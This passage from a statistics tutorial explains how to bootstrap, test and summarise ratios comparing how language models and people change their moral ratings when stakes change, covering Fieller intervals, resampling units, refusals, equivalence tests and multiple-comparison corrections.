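| Draw 1 | 5, 6, 7, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | −2.50 | 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | −1.50 | 0.60 |
| Draw 2 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | −0.75 | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | −1.25 | 1.67 |
| Draw 3 | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | −2.50 | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

In the second draw, R is more than three times its original value, mainly because the human change happened to be small. Over many thousands of draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles settle at about 0.14 and 1.2. With only four answers per group, the model may react anywhere from about a seventh as strongly as people to slightly more strongly.

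Even this interval is too narrow, because the spread of resampled averages is √((n − 1)/n) times what it should be, where n is the group size. That makes the spread 13% too small for groups of four and 1% too small for groups of 50. In Franz's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ratio slightly less often than they should have when there were fewer than 15 observations.

The bootstrap also can't produce an answer that is missing from the data. GPT-4 gave following the triage rule a rating of 7 in all 50 low-stakes runs, so every resampled average is exactly 7. But even after 50 identical answers, the chance that the next one will be different could be as high as about 6%.

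### People, model runs and stories

The steps above resample people and the model's answers but always use the same story, so the interval applies only to that story. To make a broader or narrower claim, a researcher has to resample something else.

| What the researcher resamples | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | How this model responds to this prompt, compared with the particular people who took part |
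| People and the model's answers | The model's R for this story, among people like the participants |
| Whole stories, with all their answers | The model's R for stories of this kind |

Running the model more often reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. For GPT-4's ratings of breaking the property rule, R has a standard error of about 0.22 with 50 people and 50 model runs per condition. Raising the number of runs to 5,000 would lower it only to 0.20, while doubling the number of people and keeping 50 runs would lower it to 0.17.

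*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) describes the same problem in simulated economic experiments. Model answers cost so little that researchers can collect enough of them to shrink an interval based only on their variation to almost nothing. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on resampled data, including the step that uses human data to correct the model's answers. The interval then includes the uncertainty from the small human sample, which is the main source of uncertainty when there are many model answers.

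Treating 50 answers from one model as 50 participants also inflates the sample size (Lin, *From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to one person who reads 40 sentences. Resampling GPT-4's answers is appropriate for a claim about GPT-4, but a claim about language models in general needs many models. Lin advises treating results from only a few models as descriptions of those models.

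In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, each "LLM-participant" is a run of the same model with a different random seed, which determines the items shown and their order. The bootstrap resamples whole runs 2,000 times, so it measures variation from the choice of items.

Some comparisons take their human results from published summaries, so they have no individual human answers to resample. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), for example, the bootstrap standard errors cover only the generated answers. For a ratio of changes, such standard errors would leave out most of the uncertainty. If the human standard error is available, a researcher can include the human uncertainty by drawing the human change in each repetition from a normal distribution with the published mean and standard error.

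### Resampling whole stories

Answers to the same story tend to resemble one another because they share its characters, plot and wording, so *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) resampled whole stories. Its benchmark tests whether language models can judge when new evidence should change a character's belief. In one story, Noor thinks the milk in a cappuccino is oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam is a good enough reason to change her mind, but seeing a carton of almond milk nearby is not.

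The benchmark has 2,415 items based on 221 stories. In each of 10,000 draws, Chan and colleagues selected stories at random with replacement and kept all of each story's items and answers. They used the same selection for people and models, so a draw with many hard stories was hard for both, and much of the difficulty cancelled out when they subtracted the scores. On whether a belief should change, people scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the best model, with an interval from about 6 to 9. The human answers came from only three graduate students, and Chan and colleagues point out that the interval does not cover variation in a broader population.

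To bootstrap a ratio of changes, the researcher draws stories in the same way and keeps both versions of each story, with all the human and model answers. A story drawn twice counts as two stories. For each set of drawn stories, the researcher calculates the average human change and the average model change, then divides one by the other.

Ignoring the grouping usually makes intervals too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, contains 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for four models by 11% to 27% but did not change the models' ranking.

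A nested bootstrap also redraws the answers within each selected story. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used one to measure how often models take actions that they judge to be wrong, with 32 answers per scenario. Each scenario's observed average already includes some sampling noise, so redrawing the answers adds this noise a second time. This widens the interval only slightly with 32 answers per scenario but can widen it noticeably with two or three.

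When the same people judge many scenarios, the bootstrap needs to resample both people and scenarios. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compares people's ratings of images with the prediction errors of image-generating models. It resamples participants and scenes for every estimate that depends on human ratings, but only scenes for estimates of the models' sensitivity.

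Wording also adds variation, and it can add more than the choice of items does. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) used questions in African languages that a model had first answered correctly. A user then suggested a wrong answer, calling it either possible or correct. Models were 30.4 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer when the user called it correct rather than possible. Resampling the 100 source questions gave an interval from 28.4 to 32.3, but the effect ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across the three wordings. Resampling the wordings as well widened the interval to 20.7 to 42.0. Awuni and colleagues treat this as a rough check, because three wordings cannot represent all possible ones.

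Having few stories causes the same problem. Wu and colleagues used two, so a draw contains both stories half the time and the same story twice the other half. For Mixtral's ratings of breaking the rule, resampling only the stories gives a ratio of −0.17, 0.67 or 1.78. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 1.78, however many draws the researcher makes. Two stories are too few to show how Mixtral reacts to stakes in moral stories generally.

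A bootstrap over even 20 items can be unreliable if the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a bootstrap over 20 items with 84 model answers each. In a few draws, harmful answers hardly varied, which made the standard errors unstable and raised the p-value for one effect from 0.025 to 0.18. Yet the estimated effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of draws.

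### Comparing two models

Two models can be compared reliably even when the ratio for each is uncertain. If both models answered the same story, the human change appears in both ratios and cancels when one is divided by the other. In the property story, Mixtral's rating of breaking the rule rose by 1.6 points and GPT-4's by 0.5, so Mixtral's reaction was 3.2 times as strong. The interval for this comparison is roughly 2.3 to 5.1, even though the Fieller intervals for the two ratios overlap.

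A bootstrap produces this result only if each draw uses the same resampled people for both models. Resampling people separately for each model would add human sampling error that the comparison doesn't contain.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measured how closely models' answers to questions about values matched those of Europeans. Resampling both the models' repeated answers and the human respondents showed that the differences in score between population groups were stable, even though a model's overall score was not.

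### Refusals and missing answers

GPT-3.5 gave usable ratings in only 21% to 33% of the triage queries, and just two of those ratings were for following the rule at high stakes. Those two have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so they must have been 4 and 6.

Resampling these two ratings can only give an average of 4, 5 or 6, so R would be 0.69, 0.06 or −0.56 if the other averages stayed the same. Discarding the failed queries first also ignores that the number of usable answers varies by chance. A better method resamples all 50 queries, including the failures, and averages the ratings in each draw. About 13% of these draws would contain no high-stakes rating.

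No resampling method can recover what the missing ratings would have been. A model may refuse more often when it would otherwise have given an extreme rating, or when the stakes are high. The high-stakes average would have been 1.2 if all 48 missing ratings had been 1, and 6.9 if they had all been 7. With the other averages unchanged, these worst-case bounds allow R to be anywhere from −1.1 to 2.5, so the experiment provides almost no information about how GPT-3.5 reacts to stakes in this story.

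Bounds are more useful when few answers are missing. In another experiment, Awuni and colleagues wrote the user's follow-up messages in African languages. Models were 29.3 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer when the user endorsed it than when the user mentioned it and asked them to check. About 10% of cases lacked a usable answer in at least one of the two conditions. Without those cases, the difference was 29.8 points. The worst-case bounds were 23.8 and 33.5 points, so the missing answers cannot explain the effect.

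Changing the settings to get more answers can alter the result. Saynova and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced fewer usable answers, while lower ones left almost no variation. Replacing refusals with a middle value, such as a probability of 0.5, creates data the model never produced. It is safer to report the refusal rate in each condition as a separate result, because a model that refuses more often at high stakes has reacted to the stakes even if its remaining ratings stay the same.

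The share of usable answers also shows how many of the questions a score covers. In *CineMME* (2026), a video-understanding benchmark, one model's score is based on 982 of 1,600 multiple-choice questions, partly because the provider's content filter blocked some requests. The score applies only to those 982 questions, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

### When the resampled human change reverses

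A resampled human change can have the opposite sign from the observed one. In the property story, people's average rating of following the rule fell by 0.5 points, which is 1.7 standard errors from zero. In about 4% of draws, the average rises and R changes sign.

Sorting the ratios still gives two finite percentiles. For GPT-3.5's rating of following the property rule, they are about −3.5 and 7, if the resampled averages are roughly normal. But the Fieller set for the same data contains every number except those between about −4.0 and −1.0. The percentile interval therefore leaves out a ratio of 10, which is consistent with the data, and includes a ratio of −2, which is not. Drawing more resamples would estimate the percentiles more precisely but would not correct the interval.

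Von Luxburg and Franz therefore rule out bootstrapping the ratio directly in such cases. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, a common refinement, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness but still gives finite limits. In Franz's simulations, it performed much like the simple version, and both failed when the denominator was close to zero.

The solution is to test each candidate ratio ρ, as Fieller's method does, by checking whether D_M − ρD_H is compatible with zero. The researcher calculates this quantity in every draw and keeps the candidate in the set if at least 2.5% of the values are positive and at least 2.5% are negative. The saved pairs of changes are enough to test every candidate without further resampling.

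The table shows this test applied to GPT-3.5's rating of following the property rule, where the model's rating changed by −0.4 and the human rating by −0.5.

| Candidate ratio ρ | D_M − ρD_H | Standard error | Draws on the less common side of zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.4 | 0.68 | 2.0% | Rejected |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 13% | Kept |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.42 | 50% | Kept |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6% | Kept |
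| 1,000 | 499.6 | 290 | 4% | Kept |

When the candidate ratio is very large, the model's change hardly matters, and the share in the fourth column approaches the share of draws in which the human change reverses. If the human change reverses in more than 2.5% of draws, the test never rejects large ratios, and the set has no upper or lower limit. That happens here, because the human change reverses in about 4% of draws. If it never reverses, testing candidates and sorting the ratios give the same interval.

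Von Luxburg and Franz prove that a set built by testing every candidate has the intended coverage whenever the individual tests do. Counting draws is only an approximate test, and Franz recommends Hwang's 1995 refinement. Hwang's method divides D_M − ρD_H by its estimated standard error in each draw, then replaces the multiplier t in Fieller's equation with values from the resulting distribution. In Franz's simulations, it performed as well as Fieller's method when samples were large enough. For skewed data, the coverage error of Hwang's method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for Fieller's.

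Von Luxburg and Franz advise using the same cut-off on both sides of zero in Hwang's version. Unequal cut-offs can produce a set that is unbounded in only one direction. Such a set would imply that the researcher knows the sign of the human change, even though the human data do not establish it.

### What to report

A paper that bootstraps R should state what the researchers resampled and whether they kept answers from the same person or story together. It should also give the number of usable answers in each condition, for people and for the model.

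The number of draws matters less than the resampling unit, but readers need it to judge the noise in the percentiles. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* uses 1,000 draws, and *SameFact* (2026) uses 100,000. Many studies use 10,000, as Sauter and Schirmer did. The share of the distribution below the reported 2.5th percentile is typically off by about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 draws and about 0.16 points with 10,000. *Agentic Economic Modeling* uses only 20 repetitions, which is too few to read off percentiles, so it calculates its intervals from a t distribution.

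The share of draws in which the human change is reversed shows whether the percentiles are safe to use. The table gives the expected number of such draws for the human data from Wu and colleagues.

| Story and rating | Human change, in standard errors | Reversed draws per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, follow | 4.7 | 0 |
| Triage, break | 3.8 | 1 |
| Property, break | 2.8 | 25 |
| Property, follow | 1.7 | about 420 |

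Franz considers the ordinary bootstrap safe if the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero, or fewer than about 13 reversed draws per 10,000. Between 13 and 250, the set of ratios is still bounded, but the percentile interval can be too short. For Mixtral's rating of breaking the property rule, the percentile interval runs from about 1.0 to 5.6, while the Fieller interval extends to 6.1. Above 250, the paper should report the unbounded set, or give the two changes with their standard errors and leave out the ratio.

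## What t-tests can and cannot say about the two changes

Wu and colleagues ran a separate t-test on each change instead of calculating ratios. They found significant effects of stakes in people and GPT-4 but not in GPT-3.5. A t-test divides a difference by its standard error to check whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference. But separate tests cannot show whether two changes differ, which is one of four questions to answer when comparing a model with people.

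| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Did people's judgments change? | D_H against zero |
| Did the model's judgments change? | D_M against zero |
| Did they change by different amounts? | The gap, D_M − D_H, against zero |
| Did they change by nearly the same amount? | The gap against a margin fixed in advance |

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have the same spread:

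t = (mean_high − mean_low) / √(v_high + v_low), with v = SD² / n.

In the property story, people's average rating of breaking the rule rose from 4.4 to 5.3, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 and 50 people per condition. These figures give t = 0.9 / √(0.045 + 0.058) = 2.81. Wu and colleagues, who had the unrounded data, report 2.87.

The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the true change were zero. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how precisely the data determine the standard error:

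df = (v_high + v_low)² / (v_high² / (n_high − 1) + v_low² / (n_low − 1)).

For people, the degrees of freedom are about 97, close to the maximum of 98, and the two-sided p-value is 0.006. For Mixtral's rating of breaking the same rule, t is 13.7 but there are only 55 degrees of freedom. Its low-stakes answers had four times the standard deviation of its high-stakes answers, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 low-stakes answers.

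Student's t-test assumes that the two groups have equal spreads. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch’s t-test Instead of Student’s t-test* (2017) argues that this assumption rarely holds in psychological research. De Winter, in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch’s t-test"*, replies that groups with equal averages rarely have unequal spreads. Language models may be an exception. Mixtral's ratings of following the triage rule averaged 2.0 at low stakes and 2.1 at high stakes, but their standard deviation tripled from 0.2 to 0.6.

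A significant change in a model's answers is weak evidence of a meaningful reaction, because the researcher can make even a tiny change significant by adding runs. The size of the change is therefore more informative than its p-value. For example, if answers have a standard deviation of 0.45, a change of 0.02 points gives a t of 3.1 with 10,000 runs per condition.

### Testing whether the changes differ

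GPT-3.5's rating of breaking the property rule rose by 0.4 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.17. The human rating rose by 0.9, with a p-value below 0.01. Neither test compares the two changes, so these p-values don't show that GPT-3.5 reacts less than people. *Assessing differences of significance* (Vanhove, 2014) describes the mistake of drawing that kind of conclusion in the same kind of design, where two groups each face two conditions. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even two identical experiments can easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Those two results are only 1.5 standard errors apart, and the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times as large as either result's.

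The correct test divides the gap by its own standard error:

t = (D_M − D_H) / √(V_M + V_H).

*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) recommends this test for any two independent estimates from large samples. The degrees of freedom come from Welch's formula with four groups instead of two. The table applies the test to the ratings of breaking the property rule, where the human change was +0.9.

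| Model | Model's change | Gap (95% interval) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.5 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.3) | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 (−1.4 to 0.4) | −1.05 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral | +1.6 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.4) | 2.05 | 0.04 |

The data do not show that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reacted less than people, although GPT-4's change was only 56% of the human one. Only Mixtral's change differs significantly from the human change, but rounding in the published means could put its t-value anywhere between about 1.5 and 2.6.

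Comparing confidence intervals by eye can also mislead because, as Altman and Bland warn, two estimates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Mixtral's interval (1.37 to 1.83) overlaps the human one (0.27 to 1.53), but the difference between the estimates is significant. Two significant changes in the same direction can also differ significantly from each other. Stakes significantly lowered ratings of following the triage rule by 0.5 points for GPT-4 and 1.6 for people, and the 1.1-point difference is significant (t = 2.93).

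Detecting a gap usually takes more people than detecting the human change itself. For the property rating, 50 people per condition are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the human change of 0.9, but detecting a true gap of 0.4 with the same chance would take about 250 per condition, even with unlimited model runs.

Software often tests the gap as an interaction in a regression or analysis of variance, and by default it assumes the same spread in all four groups. This has little effect when the groups are the same size. But with 50 people and 5,000 GPT-4 runs per condition, the software would estimate a common spread close to GPT-4's and apply it to people too. The standard error of the gap would fall from 0.32 to 0.10, and t would change from −1.2 to −4.2. Robust standard errors, which allow each group its own spread, prevent this false result.

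The formula also assumes that the human and model answers are independent. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer as personas based on real participants' earlier survey answers, so each person's answers may resemble those of their simulated counterpart. They analysed the human and model answers in one regression and clustered the standard errors by person, with each participant and their simulated counterpart in the same cluster.

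Some validation studies still count how often significance tests give the same result for people and a model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such studies, lists the direction and significance of effects among the things they compare. Shao and colleagues show that agreement on significance can mean little. They examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from 51 survey experiments. In 93 of the comparisons the human result was not significant, so predicting no effect every time would match the human result in those 93. GPT-4 matched it in 91 or 110, depending on how they calculated its standard errors.

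### The link to the ratio

Testing the gap is the same as testing whether R = 1 with Fieller's method, which divides D_M − ρD_H by √(V_M + ρ²V_H) for each candidate ratio ρ. The result is the t for the gap when ρ = 1 and the t for the model's own change when ρ = 0. We can therefore answer three of the four questions from the Fieller set. It is a bounded interval if people changed significantly, excludes 0 if the model did, and excludes 1 if the two changes differ significantly.

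The delta interval for a ratio can include 1 even when the gap is significant, as it does for Mixtral's property rating, where it runs from 0.5 to 3.1. The delta method calculates the standard error at the estimated ratio, 1.78, rather than at 1, which makes the distance from 1 look less certain. Testing the gap directly is a better way to test whether R = 1.

### Testing whether the changes are nearly equal

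A non-significant gap does not show that two changes are equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure that can support the claim that they are nearly equal. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest gap that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject gaps of −δ or lower and one to reject gaps of +δ or higher. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

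GPT-4's rating of breaking the triage rule has an R of 1.17, the closest to 1 among the ratios for GPT-4 and Mixtral. The model's change and the human change differ by 0.2 points, which is not significant, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. An equivalence test would therefore need a margin of nearly 0.9 points. That is almost three-quarters of the human change of 1.2, too wide to show that the two changes are similar.

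The opposite can happen in a very large study. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 is significantly different from zero, but it also passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.1.

Shao and colleagues point out that the human data alone limit what this test can show. If the human and model data are independent, no model can pass with a margin below 1.645 times the human standard error, even if its change exactly equals the human estimate. But a fixed prediction of no change passes if the margin exceeds the size of the human change plus 1.645 times that standard error. The table gives both limits for the human data from Wu and colleagues.

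| Story and rating | Human change | No model can pass below | "No change" passes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, follow | −1.6 | 0.56 | 2.16 |
| Triage, break | +1.2 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
| Property, break | +0.9 | 0.53 | 1.43 |
| Property, follow | −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Only adding more people reduces the first limit. With a margin of 0.20 human standard deviations, an experiment needs more than about 136 people per condition before any model can pass, and with a margin of 0.10 it needs about 540.

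Passing an equivalence test is weak evidence that a model predicted a real effect if a prediction of no change would also have passed. GPT-4's predictions passed with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations in 58 of the 156 survey comparisons, but a prediction of no change would have passed in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 predicted real effects, since noise alone would have produced fewer than two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of the four equivalence tests that Shao and colleagues preregistered for people's intentions to talk about or act on climate change. The human effects were so close to zero that a prediction of no change would have passed all four.

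### Choosing the margin

The purpose of the comparison should determine the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the medical example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which 9 millimetres is the difference at which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better. Moral judgments have no such established threshold, so a researcher has to decide before seeing the data how large an error would change the conclusion.

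Another approach bases the margin on disagreement among people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether replacing a human annotator with a language model alters the agreement within a group. It sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the typical variation between humans. If this rule were applied to changes, a small human sample would make the test easier to pass, because estimates from small groups vary more and would widen the margin.

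A margin can also be a share of the human change. A 25% margin, for instance, tests whether the ratio R lies between 0.75 and 1.25. This approach fails when people barely react, because the margin shrinks with the human change while the standard error does not. For example, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a test uninformative when its margin came from a human difference of −0.04.

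A margin based on an estimated change is itself uncertain. To account for this, the researcher can test whether D_M is above (1 − f) × D_H and below (1 + f) × D_H, where f is the allowed share and the human change is positive. A model whose change equals the human estimate can pass only if the human change is more than

1.645 × (1 + f) / f

standard errors from zero. That is 8.2 standard errors for f = 25% and 4.9 for f = 50%. The most certain human change in the running example, for following the triage rule, is 5.0 standard errors from zero in the unrounded data (4.7 if calculated from the rounded means). Even an exact match would therefore fail at 25% on all four ratings, and at 50% it could pass only on that one, by a narrow margin.

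### One-sided tests and constant answers

Wu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for people's ratings of following the property rule, which would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is reasonable when a theory predicts how people will react, but it is less suitable for models because it cannot detect a reversal. A model that moves strongly in the wrong direction gets a p-value near 1 and counts as "not significant", just like a model that doesn't react, whereas a two-sided test can distinguish the two.

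GPT-4's answers about following the property rule never varied, so a t-test of its own change is impossible. The gap between its change and people's can still be tested because people's answers vary. That gap is +0.5 with a standard error of 0.29, which gives t = 1.72 and p = 0.09. Welch's test also works for GPT-4's own change if its answers are constant in only one condition. Its ratings of following the triage rule were constant at low stakes, so the test's 49 degrees of freedom all come from the high-stakes answers.

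If a model always answers 3 in one condition and 6 in the other, t is infinite. In that case, testing several wordings and treating the change for each as one observation is more useful than running the same prompt again.

### Scenarios as a sample

The tests so far concern particular stories. To generalise to similar stories, a researcher can calculate the gap for each story and run a paired t-test:

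t = average gap / (standard deviation of the gaps / √k),

where k is the number of stories and there are k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is a paired test because each story supplies one human change and one model change. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* uses the same principle for experiments with two factors, reducing an interaction to a single list of differences between differences.

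The two approaches can give very different results. For ratings of following the rule, GPT-4's gap was +1.1 in the triage story and +0.5 in the property story, an average of +0.8. If the claim concerns only these two stories, the standard error comes from the variation in answers, which gives t = 3.4 and p = 0.001. If the stories are a sample of moral stories, the standard error comes from the variation between stories, which gives t = 2.7 with one degree of freedom and p = 0.23. The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4 under-reacted in these two stories but little evidence about other moral stories.

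A t-test on a list of ratios is much less reliable. In the invented example below, a model's responses change about half as much as people's in five scenarios, and people's responses barely change in the sixth.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human change | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Model's change | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gap | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
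| R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 5.00 |

In the first five scenarios, the ratios average 0.50, and a t-test against 1 gives t = −20. Adding the sixth scenario raises the average to 1.25 and changes t to 0.3, so the test no longer detects the under-reaction. A t-test on the six gaps still does, with t = −3.2 and p = 0.02.

An outlier has this effect because it increases the standard deviation as well as the average. As one ratio grows without limit, t approaches 1 or −1, no matter how many scenarios there are or how consistent the other ratios are. A single human change near zero can therefore make any list of ratios non-significant.

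A mixed-effects model handles less tidy data, such as people who each rate several stories or stories with unequal numbers of answers. It is a regression that estimates the average effects along with how much people and scenarios vary around them. If "high" is 1 at high stakes and "model" is 1 for a language model's answers, with both 0 otherwise, the equation is

rating = a + b × high + c × model + g × high × model + scenario effects + person effects + noise.

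The coefficient g is the average gap. The scenario effects need a random intercept, which gives each story its own starting level, and random slopes, which let the effect of stakes and the gap itself differ from story to story. Without random slopes, the analysis treats the gap as the same in every story and can greatly understate the uncertainty about new stories.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* fitted separate mixed-effects models to the human and LLM ratings, with random intercepts for participants and headlines. The separate fits give a ratio for the effect of politics, such as 0.86 for GPT-5.2, but don't test whether it differs from 1. A joint analysis would test this. It would also need random slopes, because the effect of the credibility label, at least, varied substantially between headlines among people.

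Mixed-effects models cannot estimate variation between scenarios well from only a few scenarios, and many programs treat people's and language models' answers as equally noisy by default. When every scenario has a similar number of answers and different participants, a paired t-test on the gaps gives nearly the same result, and readers can check it more easily. A mixed-effects model is worth the extra complexity when the same people judge many scenarios.

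### Many factors and many models

Testing many gaps produces false alarms. If 22 models react exactly like people to three factors, 66 tests at the 5% level will produce about three significant gaps on average. Holm's correction limits the chance of one or more false alarms. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the previous one, it is raised to match. The table applies this correction to the eight gaps for GPT-4 and Mixtral.

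| Model | Story and rating | Gap | t | p | Holm p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Triage, follow | +1.1 | 2.93 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | Triage, break | +0.2 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | Property, follow | +0.5 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | Property, break | −0.4 | −1.20 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral | Triage, follow | +1.7 | 4.80 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Mixtral | Triage, break | −1.4 | −3.81 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
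| Mixtral | Property, follow | +0.5 | 1.68 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral | Property, break | +0.7 | 2.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Three gaps remain significant, all from the triage story. Mixtral's over-reaction in the property story is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, is less strict but leaves the same three gaps significant.

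The result depends on which tests count as one family, so researchers should decide this in advance. Shao and colleagues registered four tests as their main family and reported eight other outcomes as descriptive. One of the four concerned a message about public support for climate action, and examined how strongly its effect depended on how far people had misjudged that support. The simulated and human results differed with p = 0.013, which became 0.051 after Holm's correction. The comparison also failed the equivalence test, so it established neither a difference nor a match.

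Equivalence tests need a correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher runs many of them and reports only the factors that passed, but not if the claim is that a model matches people on every factor, because the model then has to pass every test.

The tests are not independent, even after correction, because every model's gap on a given factor uses the same human change. An unusually large human estimate therefore makes every model's change look too small. For the ratings of breaking the property rule, the errors in GPT-4's and Mixtral's gaps have a correlation of about 0.9. If ten models all showed a smaller change than people on this rating, that could be little more evidence than if one model did.

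*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) proposes using multilevel models (also called mixed-effects models) instead of corrections for multiple comparisons. These models estimate all the gaps together and pull the noisy ones towards the average. Suppose the true gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Mixtral's observed gap of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.34, would then shrink to about 0.48. This reduces exaggerated findings without relying on a significance threshold, but it assumes that the factors are similar enough for the gap on one to help estimate the gaps on the others. If a model truly over-reacts to just one factor, the estimate of that over-reaction will be too small.

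## Combining many factors into one score

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's ratios run from 0 to 1.17 and Mixtral's from −0.17 to 1.78. Ranking models, or tracking one model across versions, requires a single score for each. There are several ways to combine the ratios into one score, and they give different results. Mixtral's combined ratio is 0.39 by one method and −0.03 by another.

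### Four ways to summarise the ratios

The table gives the common summaries for the four contrasts. Each contrast compares high with low stakes for one story and one rating. Here k is the number of contrasts, and Σ denotes a sum over all of them.

| Summary | Formula | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | Σ(D_M / D_H) / k | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Median of the ratios | the middle ratio, or the average of the middle two | 0.43 | −0.03 |
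| Ratio of summed changes | ΣD_M / ΣD_H, with the contrasts turned the same way | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Slope through the origin | Σ(D_M × D_H) / ΣD_H² | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The slope is that of a line on a plot where each contrast is a point, with the human change on the horizontal axis and the model's change on the vertical axis. The line passes through the origin and has the smallest possible sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the model's change were always exactly half the human change, all the points would lie on a line with slope 0.5, and all four summaries would be 0.5.

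Higher stakes lowered people's ratings of following the rule and raised their ratings of breaking it, and the four human changes (−1.6, +1.2, −0.5 and +0.9) happen to sum to zero. To use the ratio of summed changes, the researcher therefore has to reverse the signs of the two "follow" contrasts, for both people and models. The human changes then sum to 4.2, GPT-4's to 2.4 and Mixtral's to 1.3. The slope doesn't need this step, because reversing the signs of both the human and model changes leaves their product and the square unchanged.

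Wu and colleagues' theory predicted the direction of every change, so the researcher can decide before seeing the data which contrasts to reverse. Reversing whichever human changes turn out negative is riskier, because it makes every human change positive, including those that are mostly noise. This inflates the denominator and makes the model appear to react less than it does.

All the summaries except the median are weighted averages of the same four ratios. The mean weights the ratios equally, the ratio of sums weights each by the size of the human change, and the slope weights each by the square of that change.

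| Contrast | Human change | Weight in the mean | Weight in the ratio of sums | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, follow | −1.6 | 25% | 38% | 51% |
| Triage, break | +1.2 | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Property, break | +0.9 | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Property, follow | −0.5 | 25% | 12% | 5% |

Mixtral showed a clear effect in only one contrast, breaking the property rule, where its ratio was 1.78. That contrast has a weight of 25% in the mean but 16% in the slope. The two triage contrasts, where Mixtral showed almost no effect, together go from 50% to 79%. GPT-4's three weighted averages are close together by coincidence. Giving less weight to its ratio of 0 for following the property rule raises the score, but giving more weight to its ratio of 0.31 for following the triage rule lowers it.

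The weights matter most when one human change is close to zero. In the earlier example of six scenarios, one tiny human change produced a ratio of 5. The mean of the ratios there is 1.25, but the ratio of sums is 0.54, the slope is 0.51 and the median is 0.50. The slope gives almost no weight to a factor that hardly affects people. This makes exclusion thresholds largely unnecessary, but the slope also misses a model's strong reaction to something people ignore.

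Each weighted average is the most precise estimate of a common ratio under a different assumption about the size of the model's deviations from that ratio. The slope is best if the deviations, in points, are about equally large for weak and strong factors. The ratio of sums is best if the variance of the deviations grows in proportion to the human change, and the mean of the ratios is best if the deviations themselves do. The mean of the ratios is the hardest to defend because its assumption rarely holds when the human change is small, since a model's answers contain some noise even if people don't react at all.

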